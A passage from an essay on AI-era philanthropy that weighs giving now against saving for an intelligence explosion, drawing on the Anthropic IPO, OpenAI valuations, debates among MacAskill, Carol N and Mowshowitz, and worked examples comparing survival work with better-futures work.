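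Anthropic has since gone public, listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued the seven co-founders' combined stake of about 10% at nearly $150 billion at that price. A tenth of that stake would be worth about eight times the AI safety total for 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, the shares reached $115 that day and closed at $97.17. That drop reduced the paper value of the founders' stake by more than $30 billion, which is most of a year's giving on Ransohoff's estimate.

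OpenAI is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March (Rai, 2026, *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*). In October it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after some investors refused to invest at $1.4 trillion. It might list in the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, saying the company needed more time to work on safety. By early December OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was then seeking (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*).

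Berger attributes about half of the philanthropic money, roughly $200 billion, to the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation's share of OpenAI stayed the same, that amount would rise to nearly $300 billion at the valuation the company wants. Funders planning around these fortunes should therefore expect them to be large but shouldn't rely on any particular figure.

### The case for waiting

Funders could deliberately keep their money invested and give most of it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and so improve very quickly. MacAskill and Davidson discuss this strategy in a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, and present it as early-stage research.

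They argue that a donor who expects AI to transform the economy should also expect returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times her money, because markets don't seem to have priced in the change. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A tenfold gain would make it worth $14 trillion, and a hundredfold gain $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Some donors might do better with smaller companies, but the top of the range is believable only for someone who already expects the economy to grow enormously.

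Money might also buy much more later. Organisations now grow slowly because they have to find and train people. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, a funder could buy more research by paying for computing power. MacAskill and Davidson suggest directing these systems towards neglected areas such as biodefence, population ethics and social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences. They also expect "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do. This part of the argument applies especially well to better-futures work, because a shortage of people limits most of that work.

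They acknowledge that waiting has risks. Other donors may take the best opportunities first, or a richer world may offer fewer of them. The donor's values may change, though she could guard against this by giving irrevocable control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill worries that philanthropists may need to learn from real-world results one step at a time, which no amount of AI reasoning could speed up.

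They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because existing organisations can use a small gift without hiring anyone. MacAskill still wants large donors to give some money now. He thinks there are good opportunities to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially favours spending that would help donors give more, and more effectively, once the explosion begins.

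### The case for spending sooner

According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), written for Manifund, MacAskill suggests in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's staff think the figure should be 30–50%. Giving 10% a year, as Ransohoff assumed, would come to about 30% over three years, roughly the low end of Manifund's range.

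If everyone with a share of the $370 billion followed even the 5% figure, they would give $18.5 billion by the end of 2029, about ten times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The two sides therefore disagree much more about what to do with the other 95% than about whether AI safety funding should grow.

Carol N's main argument is that other donors' money will grow as fast as yours. Suppose you could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If you waited until your investment had grown tenfold, you would have $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year she expects from other donors, who also own AI shares, would have grown to $1 trillion a year. Your share would then be 1%, or about 2.5% if you started from Ransohoff's $40 billion a year instead. A higher return wouldn't help, because it would multiply everyone's money equally.

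Her calculation assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, as logarithmic returns imply. It is too pessimistic if AI creates many more useful things to pay for, as MacAskill expects. It also treats all philanthropy as a single pool. If the new donors mostly fund medicine and alignment research, a donor who has saved for work on the governance of space may face little competition.

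Her other arguments don't depend on how fast anyone's money grows. New organisations need time to work out what to do and earn trust, and funders need time to see which grants succeeded. She objects that handing AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This is a serious problem for survival work, since funders would be relying on the systems they were trying to make safe. She also thinks donors could usefully spend far more now, and points to the $20 billion she expected people to spend on the 2026 US elections. Large sums can clearly be spent on politics, but that doesn't mean another billion would change who governs.

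Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was harsher. He called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage quoted by a commenter on Carol N's post. He argued that by the time the donor gave her money away, she would be dead, humanity would already have lost, or things would be going well and funding would be abundant. In each case, the best chances to affect the outcome would have passed. He accepted that donors can hedge between possible futures, but objected that investing in AI may speed up what they are worried about. That concern is strongest for a donor who buys new shares, as in Anthropic's offering, because her money goes to the company. It is weaker for Anthropic's founders and staff, who already own their shares and would save mostly by not selling them.

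### How the answer depends on the split

Carol N suggested that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree about timing partly because they disagree about what is at stake. MacAskill thinks surviving futures differ so widely in value that steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Someone who believes that has less to fear from waiting, and may see more clearly what to do once the intelligence explosion begins.

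A small example shows how this works. Suppose a funder can give a dollar now or invest it for four years, and that humanity has a 97% chance of avoiding extinction and takeover in each of those years. Suppose also that each year's delay halves the good a survival grant does, because researchers must finish their work before companies deploy dangerous systems. A better-futures grant loses only a quarter of its value each year. For survival work, waiting multiplies the value of her dollar by

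investment growth × 0.97⁴ × 0.5⁴.

For better-futures work it multiplies the value by

investment growth × 0.75⁴.

The chance of survival cancels out of the second formula because a better-futures grant made today would also achieve nothing if humanity didn't survive. The table gives the value of saving a dollar relative to giving it now to the same kind of work. All the inputs are invented.

| Growth of the investment over four years | Survival work | Better-futures work |
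|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 32 |

If her money grew tenfold, the funder should spend her survival budget now and save her better-futures budget. Saving for survival work would make sense only if the investment grew more than 18-fold, while saving for better futures would need only about 3.2-fold growth. The risk of catastrophe during the four years matters little, since removing it would raise the survival figure at tenfold growth only from 0.55 to 0.63. Mowshowitz's claim that late grants lose their influence is therefore more important than the claim that the donor may be dead by then.

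Late better-futures grants could lose their influence too. MacAskill expects some choices to become permanent during or soon after the intelligence explosion. If there were a 50% chance that those choices became permanent before the funder spent her savings, the 3.2 in the table would fall to 1.6, and if the chance were above about two-thirds, she should give now. Other donors could also reverse the result. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold rise in their better-futures funding would cut 3.2 to 0.32.

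Some survival projects also take years however much money is available. A commenter named Denkenberger gave the examples of testing crops in nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks nuclear war and pandemics will become more likely as AGI approaches, so this work has to start well beforehand.

Funding the two kinds of work at different times would also change the split. Suppose the funder has $100 million, spends $80 million on survival now, and invests the other $20 million for better futures. If the investment grows tenfold, she will eventually give $200 million to better futures, or 71% of her total giving. A small share for better-futures work today could therefore be part of a sensible plan, but only if donors are setting money aside for it.

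### If AI arrives earlier or later than expected

The example fixes the date at which the saved money becomes useful, but nobody knows that date. In January 2026 Forethought published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which it describes as a rough research note. The note advises funders to consider both how likely each arrival date for AGI is and how much good their strategy would do if AGI arrived then (the strategy's "leverage").

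People sometimes argue that a donor has the most leverage if AGI is coming very soon. Forethought considers their reasons important but thinks the argument overlooks major advantages of having more time. It also wants funders to consider how good the future would be if AGI arrived soon and if it arrived later.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2029 and a 70% chance that it will arrive later, and she can prepare for only one case. If her money would do three times as much good in the early case, preparing for it has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the later case, so she should prepare for the early case, even though it is less likely. If her money would do only twice as much good in the early case, the expected value of preparing for it falls to 0.6, and she should prepare for the later case.

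When AGI arrives also affects how much a saver can give. Tenfold growth in four years is about 78% a year, so if AGI arrived after one year, a funder counting on ten times her money would have less than twice as much. But a funder who spends everything by 2029 will have nothing left if AGI arrives in 2035. AI shares offer some protection against this uncertainty, because they would probably do best if AI advanced quickly, which is when a funder would need the money soonest. But they would do badly if investors lost confidence in AI companies while the technology kept improving.

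Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. By late summer 2026, it had given more than twice as much as in all of 2025 and was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Berger said in the Asterisk debate that Coefficient wants to do this partly because of the expected wave of new money. This matches Carol N's reasoning that a dollar given before other donors arrive makes up a larger share of the total.

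Coefficient's one-off funding increase in 2026 for the charities GiveWell recommends, which mostly work on global health, is another example of spending early. A child at risk of malaria this year can't wait for an investment to grow. Reich added that if AGI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need charity, so donors who expect this should give faster. His argument is strong for poverty and disease but weaker for better-futures work, because abundance would not settle who owns distant galaxies or how people should treat digital minds.

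### What do the new donors want?

The OpenAI Foundation has said the most about its plans. Reich noted that it has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Berger told Smith that its main areas include AI resilience and using AI to prevent and treat disease, and that it hired one of his colleagues to lead the disease work. AI resilience could include a good deal of work on preventing extinction, but neither area is mainly about how good the very long-term future will be.

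On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei wrote in remarks reported by Anews that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. He also promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He was describing company policy rather than his own giving, but a donor with these priorities might fund alignment research and medicine and believe he was paying for both safety and flourishing. Faster cures would hugely benefit people alive today, but they would do little for F if a civilisation that lasted would have found the same cures a few decades later.

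What Anthropic's staff will do is even harder to predict. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, according to Smith, but Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much money to expect because each donor will decide individually. He expects well under half of all the new money to be given on the advice of existing organisations such as his.

Even a little donor interest in better futures would greatly increase the field's funding. If donors gave $40 billion a year and put 1% of it into better-futures work, that work would get $400 million a year, about six times its current total. If they instead gave 10% to AI safety and divided that money as funders do now, better-futures work would get about $144 million a year, more than twice its current total.

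A funder who expects new donors to support better-futures work should start projects now, while money for them is scarce, so that good organisations exist when those donors arrive. If she expects the donors to ignore the subject, she has more reason to save, because funding for it would still be scarce when AI systems could do much of the work. The first large gifts from Anthropic's founders will give her some evidence of what to expect.
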